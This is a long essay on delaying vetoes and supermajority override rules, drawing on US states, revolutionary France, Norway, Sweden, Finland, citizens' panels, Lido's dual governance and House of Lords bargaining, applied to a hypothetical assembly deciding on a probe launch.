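Countries rarely change their override rules, so it is hard to separate a rule's effects from those of everything else about a country. The American states are better for comparison because their governments are alike in most other ways. McGrath and colleagues count 37 states that require a two-thirds vote to override a governor, seven that require three-fifths and six that require only a simple majority. In all of them, the governor proposes a budget and the legislature then passes its own.

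They collected governors' budget requests and the budgets legislatures enacted for fiscal years 1987 to 2011, 1,162 pairs in all. For each pair they calculated the gap in dollars per resident, so a small gap meant the governor largely got what he or she asked for. They then compared states with different override rules, allowing for the size of the request, party control, the legislature's pay and staffing, the state's economy and the previous year's gap.

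The gap between the governor's request and the final budget was $20 to $33 per resident smaller, in 2000 dollars, in states that require a supermajority to override a veto. State budgets averaged about $1,500 per resident, so the effect was about 1 or 2 per cent of spending. For Alabama, a simple-majority state with 4.8 million people, the estimate implies that a supermajority rule would bring the budget $96 million to $158 million closer to the governor's request.

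Most of this comes from the two-thirds states. The estimates for three-fifths states were smaller, and McGrath and colleagues could not distinguish them from zero. There are only seven such states, so this is weak evidence that a three-fifths rule has no effect, and the direct comparison between three-fifths and two-thirds was also inconclusive. Among legislatures where the median member and the override pivot had similar views, the estimated effects were larger, and the three-fifths effect became significant in the narrowest group. The model predicts this pattern because a governor's views are then more likely to lie beyond the pivot's, where the threshold matters.

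Governors' requests might also differ from what they want. Where a simple majority can override them, governors who favour low spending may ask for even less than they want, expecting the legislature to raise the figure. This would widen the gap in simple-majority states and make a high threshold look more valuable than it is. To allow for this, McGrath and colleagues predicted each request from the governor's time in office and the state's population. They got much the same results, though only population predicted the requests. A harder problem is that the six simple-majority states are geographically clustered and may have a tradition of weak governors. The researchers acknowledge that their statistical controls may not fully capture this.

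More basically, the study cannot show whether a delaying veto, one that a simple majority can override, is any stronger than no veto. The researchers assumed that it is not, so they counted North Carolina as a simple-majority state for the years before 1997, when its governor had no veto.

### Why a veto can matter when a simple majority can override it

Schwartz (2004), in *Vetoes Overridable by Simple Majorities*, calls the theory flatly false. He argues that a veto of this kind can lead legislators to pass a different bill even if their preferences don't change during the delay. Miller identifies two conditions for this. The legislature must use sequential elimination, a procedure common in continental Europe and Latin America, in which members vote on competing versions one at a time until one wins a majority. The members' preferences must also form a cycle, in which different majorities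 prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

An invented case that meets both conditions shows how the effect can arise. Suppose the probe assembly has two proposals, one to launch under the existing charter and one to launch under a strict charter that forbids the settlers to create minds that suffer. The 300 members form three groups of 100, which rank the options as follows.

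| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Existing charter | Strict charter | No launch |
| Members worried about suffering | Strict charter | No launch | Existing charter |
| Opponents of settlement | No launch | Existing charter | Strict charter |

The opponents put the strict charter last because enforcing it would require a permanent police power over every settlement. In head-to-head votes, the existing charter beats the strict one, the strict one beats no launch, and no launch beats the existing charter, each time by 200 to 100.

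The assembly votes on the existing charter first. If it fails, the strict charter comes next and will pass. The opponents foresee this, so they vote for the existing charter to block the strict one. The existing charter passes by 200 to 100, even though 200 members would rather have no launch.

Now suppose the panel has a delaying veto, and everyone knows it will object to the existing charter. The assembly would then vote again, choosing between that charter and no launch, and it would choose no launch. Voting for the existing charter in the first round would therefore lead to no launch. The enthusiasts do not want that, so they join the worried members in rejecting the existing charter, and the strict charter passes. If the panel objects to the strict charter as well, 200 members will override the objection. The existence of the veto alone has produced a stricter charter, though no member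 has changed their mind.

This works only if members know one another's preferences, vote with the final outcome in view and don't much mind the delay. The original procedure must also have lacked a direct vote between the winning proposal and no launch. If the assembly already ended its debates with such a vote, as British and American legislatures in effect do, the second vote would just repeat it.

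The power can also hurt whoever holds it. If the panel had agreed with the opponents that the strict charter was the worst option, its right to object would have led to the result it least wanted. In *Presidential Vetoes in Latin American Constitutions*, Alemán and Schwartz (2006) find that every version of the presidential veto in the 18 constitutions they examined can hurt the president. Sometimes the veto leads to an outcome that everyone likes less than some available alternative. In seven of these countries, a simple majority can override a president's outright rejection of a bill, but they argue that even this veto can change the result. They assume that presidents and legislators calculate perfectly, which they admit is an idealisation.

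Schwartz describes his examples as ordinary but hard to observe directly. This is plausible, since the record would show only which bill the legislature passed, but for the same reason it is hard to test. For the panel, the safer conclusion is that the order of the assembly's votes could affect the value of a delaying veto, and that a final vote between the chosen proposal and no launch would be worth having with or without a panel.

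### The French veto of 1791

Congress and American state legislatures can override a veto without first facing an election. Some European kings held vetoes that only later parliaments could override, so voters had a chance to intervene.

In the late summer of 1789, France's National Assembly debated what veto, if any, to give the king. Jean-Joseph Mounier and other moderate royalists wanted an absolute veto. So did the Comte de Mirabeau, who argued that representatives could become a new aristocracy and that the king would protect the people against them. The Abbé Sieyès opposed any royal veto because he thought one man's will should not stand against the nation's. Others defended a suspensive veto as an appeal to the people. If the king and the legislature disagreed, voters would hear both sides and choose new representatives, whose decision would settle the matter. Sieyès rejected this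 too, arguing that the nation could speak only through its representatives, so there was no separate popular verdict for the king to appeal to. On 11 September the Assembly chose the suspensive veto by a wide margin.

The French constitution of 1791 exempted tax laws from the king's veto. Other decrees he refused could still become law if the next two legislatures also passed them. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, puts this wait at four to six years, but it could be shorter. Each legislature sat for two years, so a decree refused near the end of one could pass early in the next and again early in the one after, a little over two years later.

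No decree that Louis XVI vetoed ever completed the override process. In November 1791 he refused a decree that threatened émigrés with death if they remained assembled beyond the frontier after the end of the year. In December he refused another, against priests who would not swear loyalty to the new order. France went to war with Austria in April 1792, and that June he blocked two more decrees, one to deport such priests and one to set up a camp of 20,000 provincial guardsmen near Paris. On 20 June a crowd broke into the Tuileries palace and demanded that he withdraw the vetoes. He refused. On 10 August insurgents, including guardsmen from the provinces, stormed the palace, and the legislature suspended the king and gave the blocked decrees the force of law.

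The veto was only one cause of Louis's fall. He had tried to flee the country in June 1791, and many people suspected him of hoping that France's enemies would win, so a shorter delay might not have saved him. But the rule suited a wartime dispute very badly. The legislature believed it needed the decrees within weeks, and it had no constitutional way to shorten a delay of years, however large its majority. The veto's opponents could speed things up only by attacking the king's position. A panel with a long delay and no procedure for urgent cases would invite similar attacks, though it would lack the personal interest that Louis had in the émigrés, who included his brothers.

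### Norway's three parliaments

Norway's 1814 constitution contained a similar rule, which lasted much longer. A bill could become law without the king's approval if three ordinary parliaments, each chosen at a separate election, passed it unaltered. The Storting, Norway's parliament, met in ordinary session once every three years at the time, so overriding the king took about six years from the first vote.

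The Storting voted to abolish the nobility in 1815 and again in 1818, and each time the king, who also ruled Sweden, withheld his approval. It passed the bill for the third time in 1821. King Karl Johan disliked the measure and had troops gather for exercises near the capital that summer, but he gave way and approved the law on 1 August. As the House of Lords has often done, he consented once his refusal could no longer stop the bill, so the Storting never formally had to override him.

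The delay also gave the king time to find out whether the majority would last. Three elections produced three majorities for the same text, so he could hardly claim that support for it was a passing mood. There is no sign that the six years changed the Storting's position. Waiting did little harm to the bill's supporters, because Norway had few noble families and the law let living nobles keep their titles for life.

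In 1874, 1877 and 1880, Norway's Storting passed a constitutional amendment to bring government ministers into its debates. King Oscar II claimed an absolute veto over amendments because the constitution's three-parliament rule mentioned only ordinary laws. The dispute ended in 1884, after a court of impeachment removed his ministers. The framers could have prevented it by stating whether the delaying veto covered constitutional changes. The panel's rules would need a similar sentence.

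In 1905 Oscar refused to approve a separate Norwegian consular service. The Storting could have overridden him by passing the bill again after each of the next two elections, as it had done to abolish the nobility, which took six years. Instead the government resigned, and the king could not form another. On 7 June, less than two weeks after the king's refusal, the Storting declared that the union with Sweden was over.

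A delay that spans elections would clearly help the probes, because many of those voting the second time would be new members with no earlier vote to defend, and the panel could put its objection to the public as well as to the assembly. The advantage would be smaller if the voters and the new members had taken their views from the same AI advisers as the old members.

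## Who may call a delay: minorities, guardians of future people and citizens' panels

A constitution can let a second chamber or head of state delay a bill, and it can also give that power to the legislators who were outvoted on it. Sweden lets an outvoted minority delay bills that restrict certain rights. Finland allowed this for nearly all ordinary bills until 1992, and the government that ended the rule described in detail how it had worked.

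### Ten members in Sweden

Any ten of the 349 members of the Riksdag, Sweden's single-chamber parliament, can move to delay a bill that limits certain rights. Chapter 2 of the Riksdag's *Instrument of Government* (1974), the central text of the Swedish constitution, sets out the rule. The rights include freedom of expression, assembly, association and movement, protection against searches and surveillance, and the right to a public trial. The bill then waits at least twelve months, unless the Riksdag rejects it or five-sixths of those voting agree to pass it at once. After the wait, an ordinary majority can pass it. Opponents of a surveillance law once used this rule to delay it for a year.

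Ten members can start the procedure but cannot sustain the delay alone. If all 349 members vote, immediate passage requires five-sixths, or 291 votes, so at least 59 must vote against it for the delay to hold. This is essentially the hybrid that Bulmer sketched for presidents, except that Sweden gives the power to a parliamentary minority. Under such a rule, the 120 members of the probe assembly who voted against the launch could have forced a year's delay without any panel.

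The twelve months run from the day the first committee report on the bill reaches the chamber, so a Swedish government can't use up the delay during the early stages of scrutiny, as a British one can. But the rule doesn't apply to bills that extend an existing law by up to two years, so the Riksdag can renew a temporary restriction without a wait. Bills concerned only with house searches, or with prison sentences for a specific act, are also exempt unless they place special restrictions on foreign nationals. The Riksdag's own Committee on the Constitution decides whether a bill falls under the rule, so the minority depends on a committee of the body it wants to delay.

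### Finland's one-third rule

Finland replaced a parliament of four separate estates with a single elected chamber in 1906. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle laiksi valtiopäiväjärjestyksen muuttamisesta* (1991), the bill to end the rule, explains that the rule's designers wanted to give the new chamber some of the checks of a two-chamber system, in order to stop badly drafted laws and laws that rested on a small, temporary majority. Mattila (1997), in *From Qualified Majority to Simple Majority*, adds the less neutral purpose of guarding against a socialist takeover.

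In Finland's parliament, 67 of the 200 members could defer a bill after it had won its final vote. From 1907 to 1987, a deferred bill waited until after the next election. The new parliament could then pass it by a simple majority, and the minority could not defer it again. A 1987 reform shortened the normal wait to one full annual session. Only bills deferred in the last two sessions before an election still had to wait for the new parliament. The Finnish Government acknowledged that this removed one of the rule's main justifications, the minority's right to have voters weigh a disputed bill. The English text of the Parliament Act in the Parliament of Finland's *Constitutional Laws of Finland* (1992) confirms that the second vote needed only a simple majority.

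Members held 418 votes on deferring bills between 1917 and 1990, of which 113 succeeded, or about one and a half a year. The power was formally only suspensive, but most of the deferred bills never became law.

| What happened to deferred bills | 1917–1986 | Last two decades of that period |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament passed them | About 20% | 11% |
| They lapsed | About 25% | 17% |
| Parliament rejected them | 56% | 72% |

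Many of the rejections had causes other than members changing their minds over time. Until 1987, parliament had to accept or reject a deferred bill without amending it, so 22 bills deferred after the Second World War, about a third of the total, failed because their effective date had already passed. The British procedure allows a new date. Elections could also bring in a different majority. Some of the lapsed bills had been replaced by a new government version with enough concessions to satisfy the opposition, an effect of the delay that reflects bargaining more than reconsideration.

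The minority's power grew as laws became more temporary, because a long delay defeats a spending cut meant for next year's budget, while a permanent reform of the alcohol laws can still take effect afterwards. Of the 18 bills deferred from 1981 to 1990, 12 were savings measures. Mattila reports that left-wing parties used the rule in the early 1990s to block all attempts to cut welfare spending. A government with fewer than 134 seats had to negotiate every controversial bill with the opposition, and if the talks failed, it usually withdrew the bill or never introduced it.

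Mattila estimates how much power the opposition lost when the one-third rule ended, using the Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power. The index counts how often each party turns a losing side into a winning one when parties join the "yes" side one at a time, in every possible order. In an invented parliament, the government party has 110 seats and two opposition parties have 60 and 30. If 101 votes are needed, the government party is decisive in all six orders and has all the power. If 134 are needed, it is decisive in four and each opposition party is decisive in one, so together the opposition parties hold a third of the power. When Mattila assumes that governing parties always vote together, the opposition's share falls to zero once the rule ends. The calculation treats a deferral as an outright defeat, though, which is roughly fair for urgent budget cuts but less so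 for the bills that a later parliament did pass.

### Why Finland gave it up

The Finnish Government found that the rule had done little for the technical quality of laws and that members had mostly used it in disputes over who should get what. Deferred bills had not become a central issue at elections either, even in the eighty years when every deferral postponed a bill until after an election. This weakens the case for delay as an appeal to the voters, which is how some French deputies saw it in 1789. An election gives voters a chance to consider a deferred bill, but they have many other things to vote on.

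The government also argued that much of the rule's effect was hidden. Ministers drafted some bills so that they would not attract 67 opponents, dropped others, and made concessions on unrelated matters in return for the opposition's restraint. The government thought these hidden effects were probably more harmful than the visible ones, but admitted that nobody could measure them. Because it was arguing for repeal, this judgement is less persuasive than its counts.

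By the autumn of 1991, when Finland was in a severe recession, the rule looked as if it might help bring the government's economic policy to a standstill. The bill suggests that government by broad agreement can work in calm times, and perhaps when a nation's existence is at stake, but may fail in a crisis between these extremes. The Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, in *Perustuslakivaliokunnan mietintö n:o 7 hallituksen esityksestä laiksi valtiopäiväjärjestyksen muuttamisesta* (1992), agreed that an open economy sometimes needs new laws quickly. It added that voters could more easily hold parties responsible if the majority could carry out its programme and the opposition had to offer an alternative.

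The committee kept the power of deferral for bills that weakened basic income security, because the constitution did not yet protect social rights. According to *Constitution of Finland*, an online encyclopedia article, this last remaining power of deferral ended when a reform of basic rights took effect in August 1995.

Unlike the British Commons in 1949, the Finnish majority could not remove the minority's power just by waiting out its objection. The rule was part of the constitution, and changing it normally took one vote before an election and another after it, the second with two-thirds support. The committee recommended the urgent route, which avoided the wait but first needed five-sixths of the votes cast. The change took effect that September, with no election in between, so much of the opposition must have voted to give up its own power. Members of the Left Alliance, which would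 lose by the change, had supported its aim and objected mainly to its timing, because they wanted the new social rights in place first. Opposition parties that expect to govern one day have some reason to want a majority that can act, which may help explain the vote.

### Forcing a majority to answer

In a 2005 article subtitled *Forcing Accountability upon Majorities*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule uses the term "submajority rule" for a rule that lets fewer than half of a body's members take some action against the wishes of the rest. For instance, one-fifth of the members present in either house of the United States Congress can demand a recorded vote. This gives the minority control over a step in the procedure but not over the decision, since the majority can still pass the bill, though its members have to vote by name.

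A minority's power to delay remains a power over procedure only as long as the majority can wait. A recorded vote takes minutes, so it rarely stops anything and works only through publicity. A deferral of a year or more also burdens the majority, and Finland's experience shows that a heavy enough burden gives the minority power over the outcome. Accountability is then misplaced, because the minority can defeat a policy while the government takes the blame.

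How a rule counts absent members also matters. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, Vermeule (2005) distinguishes rules that require a share of all members from those that require a share of members who vote. The 67 members needed to defer a bill in Finland were a third of the whole parliament, so an opponent who stayed away made deferral harder. This was an absolute submajority rule, a type that Vermeule calls rare. If a second vote requires an absolute majority, absences count against the bill instead.

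An absolute-majority requirement therefore lets members defeat a bill by staying away, without openly opposing it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham condemned absence from a vote as a way for legislators to betray their duty and keep their reputation. Vermeule replies that absence is sometimes useful, for example when a member fears a powerful interest group rather than the public. A member who has changed sides during a delay might also prefer being absent to admitting the change. But if the delay is meant to make the majority defend its decision, letting members settle the second vote by staying away works against that purpose. Recording every member's vote, and counting only those cast, would serve it better.

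### Guardians of future people

Unlike outvoted members, people who are not yet born cannot speak for themselves, though a decision may affect them more than it affects anyone who takes part in it. International IDEA's *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026) attributes short-sighted policy mainly to electoral cycles, politicians' incentives and the difficulty of knowing exactly what future people's interests are. A guardian with a secure post might escape the first two but would still have difficulty knowing those interests.

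In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations, with Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, as commissioner. He could give an opinion on bills in most fields other than defence and foreign affairs. He had no veto, and his power was formally advisory, but the Knesset's committees had to allow him reasonable time to prepare his opinion, which gave him some power to delay. A committee working to a deadline, such as one handling the budget, could not easily ignore him when he said he needed longer.

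The Knesset did not appoint a successor when Shoham's term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. Members complained that the commission cost too much and had too much authority to interfere in their work. The second complaint suggests that the power to delay gave the commissioner real influence. But using it antagonized the members, who decided whether his office would continue, and future generations could not vote to keep it. The commission depended on an ordinary law and lacked the constitutional procedure that protected the power of Finland's minority.

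In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli, a philosopher at the University of Stavanger, would give the task to legislators instead. Ekeli starts from the fact that today's voters and politicians make decisions, on matters such as natural resources, biotechnology and nuclear energy, that people born later must live with. Under the proposal, one-third of the legislators could act when they believed that a bill threatened serious harm to future people, either by delaying its final enactment until after an election or by calling a referendum on it. The minority would make the majority defend the bill in public, but the voters or a new parliament would decide the outcome.

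Both powers have close precedents. The delay closely resembles the rule Finland had from 1907 to 1987, but covers only one kind of harm. In Denmark, a third of the members of parliament can demand a referendum on most passed bills. The Finnish Government thought the Danish power might be the more effective way to extract concessions from a majority.

One objection to Ekeli's plan is that a minority could invoke future people whenever it wanted to obstruct the government, since almost any law on taxes, debt or energy affects them. Finland's record suggests that parties would find this hard to resist. A court or committee could check each claim, as the Committee on the Constitution does in Sweden, but it would then have to judge what counts as serious harm to people decades or centuries away. Another objection is that the appeal goes to present-day voters, who may be just as short-sighted as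 their representatives. Ekeli would have to reply that public debate would make voters think harder about the future, but Finland's elections provide little evidence of this.

Another difficulty is that delay protects whatever the law already says. The Finnish Government observed that the one-third rule obstructed laws that extended individual rights as much as laws that cut them. The same problem applies to future people's interests. International IDEA's leading example is climate change, where the harm comes from failing to act, and a minority could use Ekeli's rule to delay a law that reduced emissions. The rule works much better when the danger comes from a new and lasting step, such as launching the probes, than when it comes from carrying on as before.

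In *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, Ekeli compares his plan with an older one by the political theorist Andrew Dobson. Dobson would reserve some seats in parliament for deputies of future people, elected by a group drawn from the environmental movement. These deputies would vote on every bill like other members, so they would help make decisions rather than delay them. Dobson's plan also raises the question of why one movement should choose who represents future people.

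### Chambers chosen by lot

Drawing a citizens' panel at random from the public prevents any party or movement from choosing its members. They need not raise campaign money or worry about re-election, and a large enough sample will resemble the population. But most of the well-known proposals would give these panels much more than a power to delay.

Alex Zakaras, in *Lot and Democratic Representation* (2010), proposes replacing elected upper houses in the United States with citizens' chambers. These chambers could not write laws, but they could veto bills from the elected house and force it to vote on bills stalled in committee. The power to force a vote usefully complements the veto because it helps when the problem is inaction.

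John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright go further in *Legislature by Lot* (2018). They want a chamber of citizens chosen by lot to share power equally with an elected one. Either chamber could propose laws, but a bill would need the approval of both, so each would have an absolute veto over the other's bills.

In *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2021), Arash Abizadeh proposes replacing Canada's appointed Senate with a randomly selected assembly. He argues that elections let people hold their representatives to account, while selection by lot treats citizens more equally and is harder for the powerful to capture, so a parliament needs a chamber of each kind. This argument concerns who should sit in the second chamber, and is compatible with very different powers. If the new assembly inherited the Senate's powers, it could veto ordinary bills outright but could only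 delay certain constitutional amendments, by 180 days.

Citizens chosen by lot already have a permanent role in East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, but they have no veto. Since 2019, a standing Citizens' Council has chosen topics for temporary citizens' assemblies, which make recommendations to the regional parliament. Parliament and the government must discuss these recommendations with the citizens in public and say whether they will carry them out and, if not, why. A later meeting reviews what parliament and the government have done.

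The East Belgian procedure combines advisory power with a duty to respond. Politicians must give reasons, whereas the British Parliament Acts let the Commons override the Lords after a few hours' debate without having to give any. But the procedure doesn't make politicians wait, so they could in principle act first and explain later. A delay and a duty to respond would work well together, because the delay would give the deciding body time to consider an objection and the duty would make it harder to ignore the objection during that time.

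### A delay that grows with the objection

Every rule described so far has a sharp threshold. In Finland, 67 members could delay a bill past an election, but 66 could not delay it at all. Lido, a service for holders of the cryptocurrency ether, uses a sliding scale instead. It pools its users' ether, commits it to helping run the Ethereum network in return for payment, and gives the users tokens called stETH that represent their deposits. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to the system, so depositors faced the risk that LDO holders would approve a change that endangered the deposits.

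Under a scheme called dual governance, which Lido introduced in 2025, depositors can object by locking their stETH in a special account. According to Lido's documentation, an objection has no effect until it reaches 1 per cent of all stETH. At that point it delays the execution of LDO holders' decisions by five days. The delay then rises in a straight line to 45 days at 10 per cent. For a share of *s* per cent between those limits, the delay in days is

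5 + 40 × (*s* − 1) / 9

so an objection from 5.5 per cent of stETH produces a delay of 25 days. If the objection stays at 10 per cent or more for the full 45 days, the system blocks the execution of decisions until the objectors have had the chance to take their ether out. Lido calls this a "rage quit".

The scale lets a small group get a short pause without letting it paralyse the system. Each additional objector makes a difference, so nobody has to guess whether the group will reach a single threshold. Having to lock up tokens also discourages frivolous objections. But the scheme measures the amount of money behind an objection rather than the number of people, so one very large depositor can outweigh thousands of small ones. That is easier to defend when a decision puts the objectors' own deposits at risk than when it affects everyone.

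A public body could use the same kind of scale with votes in place of tokens. For example, 26 objections from the panel might delay a decision by a month, and 50 by a year. But a public body could not as easily copy the last step, which lets Lido's depositors withdraw their money if the delay fails to change the decision. People who object to a law, or to an irreversible launch, usually have to live with the result.

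## How the cost of waiting sets the power of a delay

What objectors gain from a delay depends heavily on how much the deciding body minds waiting. A government that badly needs a bill this month will make concessions to get it, while one that can comfortably wait a year has little reason to.

### Bargaining against the clock

*A model of intercameral bargaining* (Tsebelis and Money, 1997), a chapter of the book *Bicameralism*, applies this idea to parliaments. It treats each house as a single player with a preferred version of a bill. The two versions are the ends of a line, and each house wants the final text as close to its own end as possible. The analysis builds on a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied in 1982, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. If one player refuses an offer, both must wait a round for the next one, and the dollar is worth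 a little less to each of them.

Suppose that a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today to an impatient player and 95 cents to a patient one. Whoever proposes must offer the other player at least as much as that player could get by refusing and proposing next round. If the impatient player keeps *x* when proposing and the patient player keeps *y*, then

*x* = 1 − 0.95*y* and *y* = 1 − 0.90*x*

Solving these gives about 34 cents for *x* and 69 cents for *y*. The patient player therefore gets around two-thirds of the dollar whoever goes first, although the other player loses only five cents more on the dollar from each round of delay.

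Neither player in this game can ever impose a result, so the game best fits two houses that each have an absolute veto. A delaying veto is different because one side can eventually get its way without a deal. Say a bill is worth 100 to a government if it passes now and 90 if it passes in a year. The government will reject any compromise that leaves it with less than 90, so it will give up at most 10 to avoid the delay.

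| The government's position | Value of the bill after a year's delay | Most it will concede now |
|---|---|---|
| It loses nothing by waiting | 100 | 0 |
| It would rather have the bill sooner | 90 | 10 |
| It also has an even chance of losing office first, which would kill the bill | 45 | 55 |
| A deadline will make the bill worthless | 0 | 100 |

The legal power is the same in both rows, but the veto is a formality in the top row and has practically the same effect as an absolute veto in the bottom row.

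The objecting house may get less than the maximum, because it gets only a year's delay if talks fail. If that delay is worth 3 to the objectors on the same scale, they should accept any concession worth more than 3, and the two sides will probably settle between 3 and 10. If the delay is worth 15 to them, no deal can satisfy both sides, and the bill is delayed for the full year.

Bargaining also takes longer when the objectors don't know how urgent the bill is. Suppose a patient government would concede up to 10 to avoid a delay, and an impatient one up to 40. The objectors may start by demanding 40, which a patient government will refuse. An impatient government may refuse too, hoping to pass for a patient one, so the objectors learn little from the first refusal. In *The outcomes of intercameral bargaining* (1997), Tsebelis and Money test this prediction on France, where bills shuttle between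 the two houses and the government can usually give the National Assembly the final word. The Senate's membership stayed fairly constant while control of the Assembly passed between Gaullists, a coalition of the centre and the Gaullists, and Socialists, so differences in the bargaining would mostly reflect changes in the Assembly.

Another chapter, *The process of intercameral bargaining* (1997), follows six French laws from 1971 to 1981 through the shuttle. It attributes impatience to legislators' wish to look efficient, fiscal or political crises, and the fear that a bill's supporters will defect. The book concludes that a weak upper house can gain influence simply by being patient, and that senators' expertise does not explain their influence, according to *Tsebelis and Money* on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes that carries a warning about its accuracy. According to the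 same notes, Tsebelis and Money considered six laws too few to establish cause and effect.

### The Employment Rights Bill

In the autumn of 2025, Britain's Labour government had to choose between conceding to the Lords and waiting. Most employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, and the government's Employment Rights Bill would have given them that right from their first day. On 28 October the Lords voted for the second time to replace the day-one right with a six-month qualifying period. They also made several smaller demands that day, such as a broader definition of seasonal work (Thompsons Solicitors, 2025). On 5 November the Commons rejected all the Lords' amendments and insisted on the day-one right, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

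The government gave way later that month and accepted the six-month period, to apply from January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *Employment Rights Bill stalls over unfair dismissal cap issue* (2025). But it had negotiated the change with business groups and trade unions, and the unions wanted something in return. According to HRreview's *MPs reinstate unlimited unfair dismissal payouts*, ministers agreed to abolish the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal, which was 52 weeks' pay or £118,223, whichever was lower.

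This started another dispute. Asian Trader's *Peers force fresh delay to Employment Rights Bill* reports that peers voted 244 to 220 on 10 December to replace the power to abolish the cap with a review of it. Ministers offered no further change to the bill, although Baker McKenzie thought it increasingly unlikely to pass before Parliament's Christmas break began on 18 December. The Lords backed down on 16 December, which Brightmine's *Employment Rights Bill clears Lords* (2025) attributes to government assurances and pressure from business groups.

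The timetable largely explains the November concession. The Commons had given the bill its second reading in October 2024, so the year that the Parliament Acts require had already passed. But to override the Lords, the government would still have had to end the session and take the whole bill through both Houses again, which would have taken several months. Because the bill contained so many reforms, holding out over any one of them would have delayed the others. Ministers had scheduled changes to sick pay and paternity leave for April 2026, whereas the day-one right was not due until 2027, so they gave up part of the later measure to keep the earlier ones on time. A month before the concession, Baker McKenzie's *Push-back on day-one unfair dismissal rights* had predicted that the government would not want one deadlock to delay the entire bill unduly.

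Impatience alone cannot explain the outcome in December, though, because the deadline was closer and the government conceded less. Business groups probably made the difference. In the autumn they had joined the peers in opposing the day-one right, but by December they had the six-month period they wanted, and further delay put it at risk. The peers' political position was also weaker. HRreview quotes a complaint in the Lords that 33 hereditary peers had helped defeat a manifesto promise by 24 votes.

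Ministers may also have made the November concession partly because they were persuaded on the merits. In an article for PoliticsHome, the Conservative leader in the Lords quotes Simon Wolfson, a Conservative peer who runs the clothing company Next, as saying that day-one rights would have made any external hire an enormous risk. But business groups had been making that argument for months, and the government conceded only when it was running short of time.

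### How often governments accept a defeat

The government loses many votes in the Lords and then reverses the result in the Commons, so a count of defeats doesn't measure the Lords' influence. *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords*, a 2008 study by the political scientists Meg Russell and Maria Sciara, followed defeats through to the final law and found that governments substantially accepted many of them, often on important policies. Writers on the Lords usually quote a figure of about four in ten from this research. The size of the majority against the government made no significant difference to whether the Lords won. This fits the bargaining model, since a defeat by 100 votes delays a bill no longer than a defeat by ten.

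A later article by Russell and Philip Cowley drew on four large data sets and more than 500 interviews. Russell's summary of it, *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament* (2015), describes the two Houses' influence on policy as substantial.

Since then the Lords have defeated governments much more often. UK Parliament's *Government defeats in the House of Lords* (2024) records 100 defeats for the coalition government of 2010 to 2015 and 578 for the Conservative governments of 2015 to 2024. The four-in-ten figure describes the Labour governments of the early 2000s and may not hold for these later defeats. Peers may have become more willing to vote against measures they expected the Commons to restore, or ministers less willing to settle beforehand. The Conservative leader in the Lords claims that, in the session that began in 2024, Labour had won more than half of the votes in which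 parties instructed their peers how to vote, while his own party won fewer than a third in its last session in government. He was answering complaints that the Lords were being obstructive, so he had a reason to choose a flattering comparison.

The Lords also sometimes choose not to use a strong position. In early 2024 the Conservative government urgently wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda before an election less than a year away. *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?* (Ridley-Castle, 2024) describes how peers defeated the Rwanda bill repeatedly but gave way on the night of 22 April, and it became law three days later. The government could not have completed the Parliament Acts procedure before the election, so the bargaining model implies that the peers could have demanded a great deal. Many of them evidently thought an unelected chamber should not demand that much.

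### When a delay becomes a block

A delay does the most damage when a deadline is near. In Britain, a bill on which the two Houses have not agreed dies when the session ends, as happened to the assisted dying bill in 2026. A government can bring its bill back in the next session and override the Lords, but not in the last year or so of a Parliament. The procedure takes at least 13 months and a Parliament lasts at most 60, so a bill that has its second reading after the forty-seventh month cannot become law that way before the election. Ministers then need the other parties' agreement to pass anything contested. In April 2010, the Labour government dropped its plan for a referendum on the voting system to save the rest of a constitutional reform bill before Parliament dissolved.

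Wars and financial crises can set deadlines just as effectively. Louis XVI's vetoes held up decrees that the legislature wanted within weeks. Finland's opposition could likewise delay spending cuts meant for the following year's budget.

The pocket veto turns an American president's qualified veto into an absolute one. If Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to act are up, and so prevents him from returning an unsigned bill, the bill fails and even a unanimous Congress can only start again with a new one. Whether a president can use a pocket veto depends on what counts as an adjournment. The Supreme Court ruled in 1929 that he could use one between two sessions of the same Congress, but in 1938 it ruled that he could not use one when a single house took a three-day break and left an officer behind to receive his message. Congress can usually protect itself by sending bills early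 enough that it is still in session when the ten days end, but members give up that protection when they leave important bills until the last week.

The probe assembly could face a physical deadline. If the probes had to leave within eight months to use a favourable alignment of planets, a year's delay would cancel the launch, giving the panel the binding power its designers meant to withhold. The rules could require the assembly to refer any proposal to the panel early enough for a full delay to end before the deadline. But they would also have to distinguish physical deadlines from those the assembly has created itself, for example by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for late launch.

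### When a delay becomes a formality

Spain's conservative Popular Party used its Senate majority to delay the Catalan amnesty. In November 2023 it changed the chamber's rules so that senators could take the full two months over the bill instead of 20 days. Congress first passed the amnesty in March 2024 with 178 votes, and in May it overrode the Senate's veto with 177. The eleven-week wait did the government little harm, and it risked losing office if it conceded to the Senate, because it depended on Catalan parties that had made the amnesty a condition of their support.

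Canadian legislatures can avoid waiting. Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the notwithstanding clause, lets an ordinary majority keep a law in force even if it infringes certain rights, including freedom of religion and expression. Each use expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. If a legislature invokes the clause only after a court strikes down a law, the procedure works rather like a delaying veto, because the court stops the law and gives reasons, and the legislature can restore it after reading them.

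In 2019 Quebec instead invoked the clause in advance, as part of Bill 21, which bars teachers, police officers and some other public officials from wearing religious symbols at work. This overrode any objection from the courts before a judge had heard the case, so the law was not delayed. Louis-Philippe Lampron, a law professor at Université Laval, says in CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause* that governments had avoided the clause for years because they feared political damage, and used it more often once the taboo was broken. Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have invoked it since.

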